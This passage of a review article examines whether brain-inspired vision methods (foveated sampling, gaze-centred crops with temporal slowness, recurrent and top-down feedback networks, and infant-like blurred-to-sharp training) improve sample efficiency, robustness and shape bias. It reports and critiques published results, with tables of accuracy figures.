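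The sharp region also has to be in the right place. *LLMind* (Debnath, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. With 5% of the pixels, a fixed central fovea gave 58.3% accuracy on one test, compared with 59.9% for uniform sampling. Adapting the sampling to each picture retained up to 97% of full-resolution accuracy with the same share of pixels. But the procedure adapts the sampling by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which an ordinary user would not have, so the 97% is probably too optimistic.

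None of this reduces the number of training examples. Blauch and colleagues' adapted models relied on DINOv3's pretraining and were then trained further on ImageNet.

### Temporal slowness in central vision

A February 2026 study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead tested whether central vision improves what a network learns. They used their 64 million frames of head-camera video from 931 people, mostly adults. Eye trackers recorded the wearers' gaze for only 45 of about 3,600 hours, so a separate model predicted it for the rest. The researchers cut a square, usually 224 pixels wide, around the gaze point in each 540-by-540-pixel frame.

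The training objective comes from a principle called temporal slowness. What a person is looking at usually changes more slowly than the pixels do, so two views a second or two apart should have similar representations. For a crop at time t, the network minimises

L = −log [exp(s(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)/τ)].

Here q is the network's representation of the crop, k⁺ is its representation of another crop from the same video up to three seconds away, and the kᵢ are its representations of all the crops in the batch, including k⁺. The function s measures similarity, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. The loss falls as q becomes more similar to k⁺ relative to the other kᵢ. If a person turns a cup in their hands, for example, the network learns to represent its different sides similarly.

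The baseline networks trained on full frames without the slowness objective. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested every network with linear probes on four types of task: recognising categories, distinguishing similar categories such as car models, recognising individual objects from new views or against new backgrounds, and recognising scenes. The largest gains came with ConvNeXt-B.

| Task | Full frames | Centre crops | Full method |
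|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 34.3% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Fine distinctions | 28.4% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Individual objects | 50.2% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Scenes | 39.6% | 35.4% | 41.3% |

The other two networks gained much less. Category recognition rose by 1.3 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the ViT. ConvNeXt-B also had an unusually weak baseline. Even with the full method, it reached 43.0%, below ResNet-50's 45.7% with full frames, so part of its gain may come from fixing a problem the other networks did not have.

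### How much comes from gaze

For ConvNeXt-B, 6.9 of the 8.7 points gained in category recognition came with centre crops, which use no gaze data. Following the gaze added another 1.7 points, but it added almost nothing for fine distinctions. The full-frame network also lacked the slowness objective, so the 6.9 points may reflect that objective as well as the cropping.

The ResNet-50 results allow a cleaner separation, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues varied crops and slowness independently.

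| Training of ResNet-50 | Categories | Fine distinctions | Individual objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 45.7% | 33.8% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| Full frames with slowness | 46.3% | 33.8% | 64.7% | 44.3% |
| Gaze crops | 46.0% | 34.9% | 57.9% | 40.3% |
| Centre crops with slowness | 46.6% | 37.8% | 62.8% | not given |
| Gaze crops with slowness | 46.9% | 38.4% | 67.0% | 43.0% |

For fine distinctions, crops and slowness each added little alone but 4.6 points together. For individual objects, slowness accounted for most of the gain. Replacing centre crops with gaze crops added 4.2 points for individual objects but less than one point for categories and fine distinctions. With the ViT, gaze crops added only one point for individual objects and almost nothing for categories or fine distinctions.

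Differences of less than a point are hard to trust, because category accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the researchers trained ResNet-50 on three much smaller samples of the video. They conclude that simulated gaze helps object learning "(weakly)". The centre crop is also a strong baseline, because people tend to turn their heads towards what they are looking at. A comparison with random crops would show more clearly how much it helps to train on the part of the scene a person is looking at.

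Cropping probably helps because it removes background. Crops of 224 or 336 pixels made the networks rely more on the object and less on its surroundings, while crops of 112 pixels often cut off part of the object and gave the worst object recognition. Scene recognition improved steadily as the crops got larger, probably because a scene such as a kitchen is mostly background.

A crop discards the periphery, which a real eye still sees coarsely. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of keeping a coarse periphery, also with a slowness objective. On videos of hand-held objects, a small CNN reached 60.8% with ordinary images, 61.3% with peripheral blur and 63.4% with a fisheye-like warp that imitates cortical magnification. On recordings of toddlers playing with toys, the corresponding figures were 86.3%,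 85.2% and 86.9%. Three repeated runs typically varied by one to three points, so only the gain from the warp on the first dataset stands out.

The warp also helped slightly when the objects had a plain black background, so Yu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the objects looking bigger. Cropping can also make objects look bigger, but the warp beat all but the smallest crops, which suggests that the periphery contains some useful information.

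### Learning from few images

In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' test with 1% of ImageNet's labels, the full method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.2% to 20.3%, but training with slowness and full frames alone reached 20.1%. With 10% of the labels, the full method was no better than the baseline.

In the other test, the classifier was given one labelled picture of each of 100 objects and had to recognise the objects from other angles. ResNet-50 improved from 64.5% to 80.1%, and the ViT from 79.2% to 86.9%. For ResNet-50, slowness alone reached 75.6% and gaze crops alone 69.7%, so both contributed. Together they make better use of labelled examples, though on a narrow task that closely matches the training objective. The comparison does not show that they reduce the amount of video needed, because every network trained on the same 64 million frames.

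Blauch and colleagues found a hint that foveation also helps networks learn more from a fixed training set. They trained small CNNs from scratch, sampling each image at about 4,096 points per glimpse. Moderately foveated networks were more accurate on new images than uniform ones, even though the uniform ones fitted the training images more closely. However, training and testing on smaller crops improved the uniform networks when they could take 20 glimpses and left the foveated ones unchanged, so ordinary cropping can provide part of the same benefit.

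*Mind the GAP* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of sample efficiency. Its glimpse model finds places that differ from their immediate surroundings, such as the corner of a shape, and visits the most distinctive one first. It then blocks that place and moves to the next, usually until it has taken 15 glimpses. A transformer-like network receives what is at each place and, separately, the place's coordinates. The paper compares this model with the same kind of network given the whole image, on simple drawings of shapes. Some tasks concern the shapes' positions and others whether shapes are the same, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

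| Training images | Positions, glimpses | Positions, whole image | Same or different, glimpses | Same or different, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.2% | 52.2% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| 250 | 93.4% | 52.4% | 86.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 60.9% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 93.5% | 96.2% | 52.2% |

On the position tasks, the glimpse model did as well with 250 images as the whole-image network did with 10,000. But the whole-image network was a transformer trained from scratch, which is a weak baseline with so few images. A ResNet, which is a CNN, reached 94.9% with 1,000 images, and the glimpse model needed between 250 and 500 to match it, or two to four times fewer. The glimpse model's advantage over the ResNet is much larger on the same-or-different tasks, where the ResNet scored only 56.9% with 1,000 images.

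Most of the benefit came from where the glimpses landed. When Kolner and colleagues moved each glimpse to the nearest point on a coarse grid, accuracy on the same-or-different tasks fell from 93.1% to 58.6%. Log-polar glimpses performed about as well as stacks of patches at three resolutions. Finding the informative places is easy in a picture of a few outlines on an empty background, but much harder in a photograph of a street.

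### Robustness to new conditions

*Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026) reviews earlier claims that foveation makes networks robust, some of which come from Deza's own work. In 2020, Deza and Talia Konkle found that foveated networks tolerated distorted scenes better than matched networks without a fovea. The same year, Manish Reddy Vuyyuru and colleagues reported that cortical magnification and several gaze points increased resistance to adversarial attacks. In 2024, Anne Harrington and colleagues found that training on images with simulated peripheral vision helped networks detect objects but not classify them.

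Pramod and Deza suggest that a fovea acts as a regulariser, discouraging a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. Each eye movement changes which parts of an object are sharp, much as data augmentation would. An experiment by Brian Cheung and colleagues (2017) fits this explanation. Their network learned where to place its sampling points and developed a fovea. It recognised objects better than a network with uniform sampling under several viewing conditions, but the difference disappeared when the uniform network was trained on images at several resolutions.

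Recent tests give mixed results. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers on objects against seven backgrounds and tested them with five new backgrounds. The full method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 22.8% to 28.3% but barely changed the ViT's. Gaze crops without slowness lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 17.0%, so central vision alone did not make it robust to new backgrounds. Kolner and colleagues' glimpse model did better on a simpler task, judging whether two shapes of an unfamiliar kind were the same. It averaged 89.6%, compared with 71.2% for a ResNet.

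*Eye, Robot* (2025) tested a robot that learns to follow objects with a moving camera. The foveated version received four 224 by 224 images at different zoom levels, and the uniform version received one 448 by 448 image, which has the same total number of pixels. The uniform version lost a toy bear at about two metres, while the foveated version followed it about five times as far because its zoomed-in image still had enough pixels on the bear to make it recognisable. The foveated version was also harder to distract with another object.

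## Recurrent and feedback connections

Glimpse models process an image several times because the gaze moves. The visual cortex also keeps processing a single view after the first sweep of signals from the eye to IT, because neurons exchange signals within each area and higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Most image-recognition networks have no such loops. Researchers who add them hope the network will use context to resolve ambiguities in an image, and so tolerate damaged images better and need fewer training examples.

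### Connections within an area and between areas

*Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* distinguishes three kinds of connection. Bottom-up connections carry signals from lower areas to higher ones, lateral (or horizontal) connections link neurons within an area, and top-down connections run from higher areas to lower ones. Researchers call a network recurrent if it has lateral or top-down connections.

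An ordinary CNN has only bottom-up connections and computes each layer once, in order. Suppose it has to outline a zebra. Its early layers respond to the stripes as strongly as to the edge of the body. A later layer may detect the whole animal, but it can't send feedback to weaken the early layers' response to the stripes. The edge detectors within a layer also don't affect each other, so clear pieces of the outline can't strengthen the response to a faint piece between them.

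A recurrent network processes the same image over several time steps. In simplified form, the activity h of one layer at step t is

h(t) = f(W∗x + U∗h(t−1) + V∗g(t−1)),

where x is the input from the layer below, g is the activity of a higher layer, ∗ means applying a filter at every position, and f is a simple function. U contains the lateral weights and V the top-down weights. Without those two terms, the formula describes an ordinary CNN layer. The weights stay the same at every step, but their effects spread. If U is a 3 by 3 filter, each extra step extends a unit's reach by one position in every direction, so after seven extra steps it can receive signals from a 15 by 15 region.

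*Recurrent network dynamics explain the time course of perceptual grouping* (Roelfsema, 2026) describes how spreading activity might group the parts of an object. A recurrent network learned to spread enhanced activity from one marked point across the rest of an object in natural images. In this account, local boundaries control the early spread. Later, top-down signals about the object's identity carry the activity across internal edges, such as the border between a shirt and trousers. The network's timing predicted how long people took to respond. This is evidence about human vision and does not establish that recurrent networks learn from fewer images.

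Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network that gives identical answers. Eight steps of one layer become eight layers in a row. This is a reason to doubt that recurrence adds anything a large feedforward network lacks, but they still favour recurrence, partly because it packs a long computation into limited hardware. For sample efficiency, the important difference is that the unrolled layers share one set of weights, while ordinary layers each learn their own. Sharing weights over time, much as convolution shares them over space, may reduce the number of examples needed if the right computation repeats the same operation.

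### Suppression, then facilitation

The feedback gated recurrent unit (fGRU) is one of the designs closest to biology. *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection* (Linsley, Kim et al., 2020) bases it on a 2018 model of V1 by Mély, Linsley and Serre that explains why the surroundings of a patch can change its apparent colour or tilt. The fGRU learns its connections by backpropagation, whereas Mély and colleagues set their model's connections by hand.

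Let Z be a unit's bottom-up input and H its activity from the previous step. The unit first suppresses the input:

S = [Z − (αH + μ) · C₁]₊.

C₁ is a weighted sum of the previous activity of nearby units, α and μ are learned constants, and [ ]₊ sets negative values to zero. Because H appears in the suppression term, the same neighbours suppress a unit more when it is already active.

The unit then strengthens what is left, using a second weighted sum, C₂, of the neighbours' values after suppression:

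H′ = [ν(S + C₂) + ω · S · C₂]₊.

Here ν and ω are also learned. The new activity is a mixture of the old activity and this candidate, (1 − g)H + gH′, where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on S.

For example, take Z = 1, H = 0.5, C₁ = 0.6, α = 1 and μ = 0.2. Suppression removes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which leaves S = 0.58. If C₂ = 0.3, ν = 1 and ω = 0.5, the candidate is 0.88 + 0.09 = 0.97. A gate of 0.5 then gives a new activity of about 0.73. At the next step, Z is the same, but the activities of the unit and its neighbours have changed, so the result changes too.

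The same unit can serve as a top-down connection. Z is then the activity of a lower layer and H the activity of a higher one, so the higher layer first suppresses parts of the lower layer's response and then strengthens or fills in the remainder.

### Finding contours with few photographs

Linsley and colleagues inserted fGRUs into existing networks and called the result γ-Net. They tested it on BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs on which people have traced the outlines of objects. Only 200 of these are for training. They compared γ-Net with BDCN, then the best feedforward network for the task, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of predicted contours that are correct with the share of true contours the network finds, and a perfect score is 1.

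Trained on all 200 photographs with data augmentation, γ-Net scored 0.802 and BDCN scored 0.806, compared with 0.803 for people. Linsley and colleagues then trained both networks without augmentation on 10, 20 or all 200 photographs. γ-Net outperformed BDCN at all three sizes. With 10 photographs it matched BDCN trained on 20, and with 20 it matched BDCN trained on 200.

The tenfold figure is less striking given that flipped, rotated and rescaled copies of the same 200 photographs were enough to bring BDCN level with γ-Net. Both networks started from a CNN already trained on ImageNet, so the experiment measures how many examples a trained network needs to learn a new task. BDCN overfitted immediately on the smallest training set, and trying three step sizes did not help.

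In a second test, networks were trained from random weights, without pretraining, to find cell membranes in electron microscope images of mouse brain and retina. γ-Net had about 450,000 parameters, and the U-Net it was compared with had about 600,000. They again performed similarly with the full, augmented datasets, and γ-Net did better with every reduced one. Its advantage therefore does not depend on ImageNet pretraining or on having more parameters.

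γ-Net paid for this in computation. It ran for eight time steps and took 1.8 seconds per photograph in training, compared with 0.1 seconds for BDCN. For membranes the times were 0.7 and 0.06 seconds.

Linsley and colleagues also trained altered versions of γ-Net on the photographs. At every training set size, the full version beat versions with only a single time step, only lateral connections or only top-down connections. The most informative alteration was the unrolled feedforward network, which kept all eight steps but gave each step its own weights. It did the same amount of calculation with more parameters and also did worse, so extra computation alone does not explain γ-Net's lead over its variants. Reusing the weights helped, as one would expect if refining a contour is the same operation each time. The outputs at successive steps were consistent with this, as γ-Net began with a coarse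 map of edges and gradually removed a zebra's stripes while keeping its outline.

### An illusion as a by-product

γ-Net also reproduced a human visual illusion. When a striped disc sits inside a ring of stripes with a slightly different tilt, people see the disc as tilted away from the ring. If the difference in tilt is larger, they see it as tilted towards the ring.

Linsley and colleagues froze the networks they had trained on contours and fitted a small decoder to read the orientation of stripes from each network's output, using 100,000 pictures that each had stripes of a single orientation. They then tested the decoder on pictures with a striped disc and a striped ring. With γ-Net, the decoded orientation of the disc shifted away from the ring's when the two differed by about 30 degrees and towards it when they differed by about 60. BDCN did not show this pattern.

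They then trained γ-Net further until it gave the disc's true tilt. A control network received the same extra training on plain stripes. Both became worse at finding contours in photographs, but the network without the illusion became significantly worse than the control. It marked more low-level edges and fewer object boundaries.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that the illusion is a by-product of circuits that make contour detection efficient. The experiment supports a looser link between the two. To report the disc's true tilt, a network must ignore the surroundings, which could harm any network that uses context to find object boundaries, whether or not it has the illusion. One altered version of the γ-Net, with only long-range lateral connections, also showed the whole illusion but was worse at detecting contours than the full network.

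### Reading distorted letters

Earlier, in 2017, Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious claimed a larger gain in data efficiency for their Recursive Cortical Network, which could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. The network assembles letters from short pieces of contour. Lateral connections keep neighbouring pieces aligned, and top-down signals help determine which letter a piece belongs to when letters overlap. The team claimed that the network read text in photographs better than deep networks while using 300 times less training data.

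That factor comes from the test with photographs, not from the CAPTCHAs, and both tasks suit the design unusually well. There are few letters, and their outlines define them regardless of colour and texture. The separation of outline from surface is built into the network, so the network did not have to learn it. The factor also compares the training sets of different systems, and a system with a large training set may not have needed all of it. An object such as a dog would be a much harder test, because its outline changes with every movement and it has a characteristic coat.

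### Deep Feedback Models on ImageNet

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, tested sample efficiency on ordinary object recognition. They turned a whole ResNet-50 into a loop. After each pass, part of its output becomes a set of extra channels, which the network receives along with the image on the next pass. The accumulated output h follows

h(t+1) = h(t) + e⁻ᵗ · F(x, v(t)),

where x is the image, v(t) is the feedback and F is the network. The factor e⁻ᵗ keeps the loop stable by giving later passes less weight. Over five passes the weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02.

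The feedback model and a plain ResNet-50 were each trained on 1 to 512 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with five runs at each size, and also on the full dataset.

| Images per class | Plain ResNet-50 | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 0.12% | 1.60% |
| 512 | 59.00% | 64.43% |
| All (about 1,280) | above 72% | above 72% |

With eight images per class, the feedback model was 13 times as accurate as the plain network, which had learned almost nothing. The plain network classified about 60 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs correctly, and guessing would get 50, or 0.1%. Any network that learned a little would have beaten it by a large ratio.

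A carefully tuned ResNet-50 can do far better with so few images. In 2019, Zhai and colleagues at Google reached about 25% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 13 images per class. Calhas and Oliveira trained both their networks with an aggressive schedule, in which the step size rose to 1.0 with only 32 images per batch. They chose it partly to expose instability in the feedback loop, then added the decay factor and other features to make their model stable under it. They made no such changes to the plain network. The difference at eight images may therefore reflect the training schedule more than feedback.

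The comparison at 512 images is more meaningful, because both networks had learned to classify. If the plain network's accuracy on the full dataset is taken as 72%, interpolation gives about 750 images per class for it to reach 64.43%, so feedback would reduce the number of images needed by about a third. However, the feedback model makes five passes per image, so it would need more than three times as much computation to reach the same accuracy if both networks go through their training sets equally often.

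Calhas and Oliveira fitted a power law to each learning curve and found a steeper slope for the plain network. The feedback model's early advantage shrinks with more data, as Model A's did in the invented example at the start. But part of the steepness is an artefact, because the plain network stayed at chance from one to eight images and later caught up, and a straight line through those points has to rise quickly.

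They also describe the feedback model as more robust to noise. They tested this with a smaller ResNet on images of 64 by 64 pixels, adding noise in both training and testing. Without noise, accuracy was 41.8% for the feedback model and 36.3% for the plain network. At the highest noise level, it was 27.8% and 26.0%. The feedback model was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost 14 points to the noise, while the plain network lost 10. They attribute the narrowing gap to both networks approaching random guessing, but this is hard to accept because both scores are more than 250 times the chance level.

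### What a compute-matched baseline would show

A fair control for a recurrent network that makes five passes is a network that does the same amount of useful computation without feedback or reused weights. If the two performed equally well, the recurrent network's gain would come from the extra computation, but if the control did worse, the difference would come from either feedback or the reuse of weights.

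Calhas and Oliveira did test a control with the feedback set to zero, though only on medical images. The scores below are averages of their published AUC results. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The corrupted images are eight damaged versions of the retina test set.

| | Five medical datasets | Corrupted retina images |
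|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Five passes, feedback set to zero | 0.896 | 0.688 |
| Five passes with feedback | 0.895 | 0.697 |

Feedback added about 0.009 on the corrupted images but made no difference on average on the uncorrupted ones. Calhas and Oliveira report that the advantage is statistically significant across datasets (p = 0.015), but the uncorrupted datasets cannot have contributed to this, and eight versions of one test set are not independent evidence.

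The control is also weaker than it looks, because it performs as many calculations as the full model but gains nothing from four of its five passes. According to the paper's equations, each pass depends only on the image and the feedback. With the feedback at zero, all five passes produce the same output, and adding them up only multiplies that output by a constant. The control's lead over the plain ResNet-50 must therefore come from some other difference in how the two networks are built or trained, and that difference could also account for some of the feedback model's lead on ImageNet.

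*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* provides a better-matched test of lateral connections. It compared CORnet-S, a CNN that repeats the calculation within each of its first four blocks, with two feedforward networks. The shallow one had the same number of layers without the repetition, and the deep one had extra blocks to match CORnet-S's number of operations. All three were also trained on blurred images. Blur training improved predictions of brain responses much more for CORnet-S and the deep network than for the shallow one. CORnet-S and the deep network also achieved their best ImageNet-C scores and a higher shape bias with blur training, and the difference between them was negligible. If the shallow network had been the only comparison, recurrence would have seemed responsible for a gain that extra depth provides equally well.

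This result and the γ-Net ablation support different conclusions, perhaps because the amount of training data differed. The unrolled γ-Net had to learn separate weights for eight steps from at most 200 photographs, so sharing weights left much less to learn from those few examples. CORnet-S and the deeper network it was compared with were trained on a large dataset, which had enough examples for the extra blocks. Training a recurrent network and its unrolled version on ImageNet subsets of several sizes could test this explanation. It would also show whether the recurrent network's advantage disappears with enough data or persists as a fixed reduction in the data needed.

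### Lateral and top-down connections compared

Most early studies compared a feedforward network with one that had both lateral and top-down connections, so they could not show which kind helped. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* was an exception. Its recurrent networks lost less accuracy than feedforward ones when debris covered the target or Gaussian noise was added, but not when other objects cluttered the image. Lateral connections helped more with debris, and top-down connections helped more with noise. *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise* (2022) is consistent with the result for noise. It used predictive coding, a scheme in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones, and found that networks relied more on these predictions as the noise increased.

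Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, objected that the networks in the earlier comparison of lateral and top-down connections had different numbers of parameters, and that most studies had trained only one network of each design. Their own experiment, published in *Patterns* in October 2026, is better controlled. Every network had three convolutional layers with lateral connections and processed each CIFAR-10 image for ten time steps. Half of the networks also had a top-down connection from the third layer to the first. The others had more filters to compensate, so the networks had 1.59 million parameters with feedback and 1.57 million without.

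Ten networks were trained for each of four combinations: with or without feedback, and with or without dropout. Dropout silences a random half of the units at each training step. It is a standard way to reduce overfitting, and here it also served as a crude imitation of the variability of real neurons. On clean images, all four combinations reached about 70% accuracy, and the networks without feedback did slightly better.

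### Feedback helps only with dropout

Greco and colleagues then added strong noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Feedback made the networks less accurate on noisy images unless it was combined with dropout, in which case it made them more accurate. Networks with both outperformed all the other versions as the noise increased. Greco told the press service idw that the team had assumed top-down feedback alone would be sufficient (*Brain research*, 2026).

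The networks with both feedback and dropout also did best against strong adversarial perturbations, though feedback helped somewhat even without dropout. The differences were modest, with all four types scoring between the low thirties and the low forties under the strongest attack. Greco and colleagues computed each perturbation in a single step on a separate small CNN and then showed the altered image to their networks. This is a weaker test than an attack computed on each network itself.

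The noise test has a similar limitation. It used fresh noise at each of the ten time steps, as Maier (2026) points out in *Feedback Needs Noise*, so a recurrent network could average it out. Averaging ten independent samples reduces the standard deviation of noise by a factor of about 3.2. The grain in a photograph is the same at every time step, so the benefit may be smaller for ordinary damaged images. The networks with and without feedback could both average over time, so averaging alone does not explain the difference between them, but feedback may simply make the averaging more effective.

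To look for the cause, Greco and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the first layer's activity, which is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. (A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two.) In networks with both dropout and feedback, the dimension fell when the top-down signal was added to the bottom-up one, whether the images were clean, noisy or attacked. Without dropout, it fell only on noisy images. They suggest that dropout stops units from depending on particular partners, while feedback uses information about the likely object to stabilise the activity of the whole layer. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not change the dimension directly to test whether robustness followed.

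The networks give an answer at every step, so a user can stop them once confidence is high enough. When the stopping point was chosen to balance speed and accuracy, networks with both feedback and dropout answered about twice as fast as those with neither, but lost about 10% in accuracy. A single-pass network cannot be stopped early unless its designers add intermediate outputs.

Maier's summary of the *Patterns* paper describes two further controls. Keeping dropout on during testing lowered every network's accuracy, so the benefit comes from how dropout shapes learning. Replacing dropout with Gaussian noise in the units' activity made the networks less robust, and feedback then gave no advantage. This weakens the biological interpretation, because added noise resembles the variability of neurons at least as closely as switching off half the units does. The result also differs from the VOneNet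 experiments, in which noise inside the network gave some protection without feedback.

Greco and colleagues repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 95% of the pixels corrupted, networks with feedback and dropout improved from step to step, while those trained without dropout stayed close to chance. The loss of accuracy on clean images was larger than on CIFAR-10. All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The researchers trained them without data augmentation so that none would see corrupted images in advance, but this leaves open whether feedback would still help a network that had trained on noisy images.

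Results from another task also suggest a small effect. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues based the feedback connections in audiovisual networks on the anatomy of the cortex. The feedback gave the networks a lasting preference for visual evidence, as people have. eLife's assessment of the study calls the benefits for learning and robustness "modest but meaningful".

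## Training in the order in which infant vision develops

Researchers can also borrow from biology without changing a model's architecture. Some train an ordinary network on images ordered so that the first ones look roughly as they would to a newborn and later ones gradually become sharper and more colourful.

A newborn's vision is blurred, with weak contrast and little colour. Newborn acuity is about 20/600, so a baby must be 20 feet away to see what an adult can see from 600. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time-Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) uses the term "adaptive initial degradation" for the hypothesis that this poor start is useful. Without fine detail, an infant has to recognise a face from the arrangement of its large parts, and may keep doing so after the detail becomes visible.

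### Children treated for cataracts

The main evidence from people comes from children born with dense cataracts, which let light into the eye but block any clear image. In 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues reported on people whose cataracts had been removed in the first months of life. Years later, these people could tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes or mouth, but had trouble when only the spacing between the features differed. In 2024 Marin Vogelsang and colleagues reported that children who gained sight years after birth, when their retinas had already matured, were much worse at recognising greyscale pictures than coloured ones. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, treat both findings as support for the hypothesis, because these children had skipped the blurred or colourless stage.

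But the children had also missed months or years of all patterned vision, which could cause lasting problems by itself. Le Grand's patients may not have skipped the blurred stage either. In 1999 Daphne Maurer and colleagues measured the acuity of infants treated for cataracts by the age of nine months, and found that immediately after treatment it was no better than a newborn's. The cataract studies are good evidence that early visual experience matters, but they cannot show that blur is the useful part of it. With an artificial network, researchers can change only the blur.

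### Earlier training from blurred to sharp images

In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained a CNN to recognise faces, first from blurred pictures and then from sharp ones. Its first-layer filters became tuned to coarser patterns, and it recognised faces across a wider range of blur than networks trained in other orders. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) reported in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that early blur also helped a CNN learn everyday object categories.

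The gains in robustness were much smaller for objects other than faces. Networks tended to forget what they had learned from blurred objects once training moved on to sharp ones. Vogelsang and colleagues cite three studies in which mixing different levels of blur throughout training worked better than going from blurred to sharp. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) describes another network, trained on many levels of blur for reasons unrelated to development, that also became more robust and relied more on global shape.

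Mixing blurred and sharp images is also arguably as natural as showing them in sequence. Adults still see blur when an object is out of focus or far from the centre of gaze, as *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) points out, so sharp images never completely replace blurred ones.

Vogelsang and colleagues tested the order again by training AlexNet on ImageNet in four ways: with sharp images throughout, blurred images throughout, blurred then sharp images, and sharp then blurred images. The blurred-then-sharp network did best across sharp and blurred test images, though it was still far from perfect, and the reverse order had no such advantage. In a parallel experiment, training on greyscale and then colour images also beat the reverse order. But a network trained only on greyscale images also coped well with coloured ones, so the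 colour stage was barely needed.

They then tested whether the brain's declining capacity for change helps preserve what infants learn. They imitated this decline by reducing the learning rate halfway through training, so later images changed the weights less. Accuracy improved by at most six percentage points, and it also rose slightly with other training orders. Replacing the sudden switch from blurred to sharp images with five gradual steps made almost no difference.

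### How the developmental visual diet works

Earlier studies mostly simulated blur alone, in a few fixed steps. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. Their "developmental visual diet" (DVD) uses these curves to alter the training images.

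Each pass through the training images, or epoch, represents one, two or four months of life. Training lasts 300 epochs, so at two months per epoch the network reaches age 25 halfway through. The images for each age go through three changes.

**Acuity** determines how much blur to add. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity x, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x).

For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives about 9 pixels at a newborn's acuity of 20/600, 1.5 pixels at 20/100 and 0.3 pixels at an adult's 20/20.

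**Contrast sensitivity** determines which parts of the image are too faint to see. A Fourier transform breaks the image down into striped patterns of different widths and orientations, each with its own strength, or power. DVD deletes every pattern with a power below

T = βP(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

and rebuilds the image from the rest. P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at age t as a fraction of its adult peak, t is in months, and β and λ are constants. In the version called DVD-B, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. At birth, when C is close to zero, the threshold is therefore about one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. If C had reached 0.9 at 200 months, the threshold would be about one part in 133,000.

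**Colour** is set by mixing the coloured image with its greyscale version. The coloured image's share rises from 0% at birth to 100% in adulthood.

### Shape bias and accuracy

Lu and colleagues tested 48 combinations of the three settings (months per epoch, β and λ) on a set of 280,000 images. They found a trade-off between accuracy and shape bias and selected three versions. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias and DVD-B is a compromise. They then kept the settings fixed and trained a ResNet-50 with each version on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories.

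| Training | Months per epoch | Accuracy on ecoset | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 63.0% | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 65.0% | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 58.7% | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | not given | 0.90 |

DVD-P doubled the shape bias and gained two points of accuracy, while DVD-B lost about four points. The two-point gain comes from a single run of each network, so it could be partly luck, but the rise in shape bias is far too large to explain that way. The rise also appeared on ImageNet, with eight other architectures, including vision transformers, and with two kinds of self-supervised learning. It emerged by a simulated age of 20 months, after only 10 epochs, and mostly persisted once the images became sharp.

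Shape bias can rise because a network becomes worse at recognising textures, as the earlier tests with degraded networks showed. But DVD-B made more shape-based choices than the ordinary network, so a loss of texture-based choices cannot fully explain its higher score.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench is a better test of whether a network can use an overall shape. It contains 6,874 pictures in which the contents of a scene form the outline of an object, such as houses in a medieval village that together form a guitar. The network chooses one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each picture. Shape recall is the share of pictures for which it names the hidden object, and scene recall is the share for which it names something belonging to the scene.

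| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.3% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% |
| Best vision transformer tested | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% |

DVD-S identified the hidden object four times as often as the ordinary ResNet-50. Its scene recall was 20.1%, compared with about 60% for most other models, and in roughly 44% of cases it identified neither the object nor the scene. The network trained on stylised images has a high shape bias but did poorly on this test, which is further evidence that this test and the shape-bias test measure different things.

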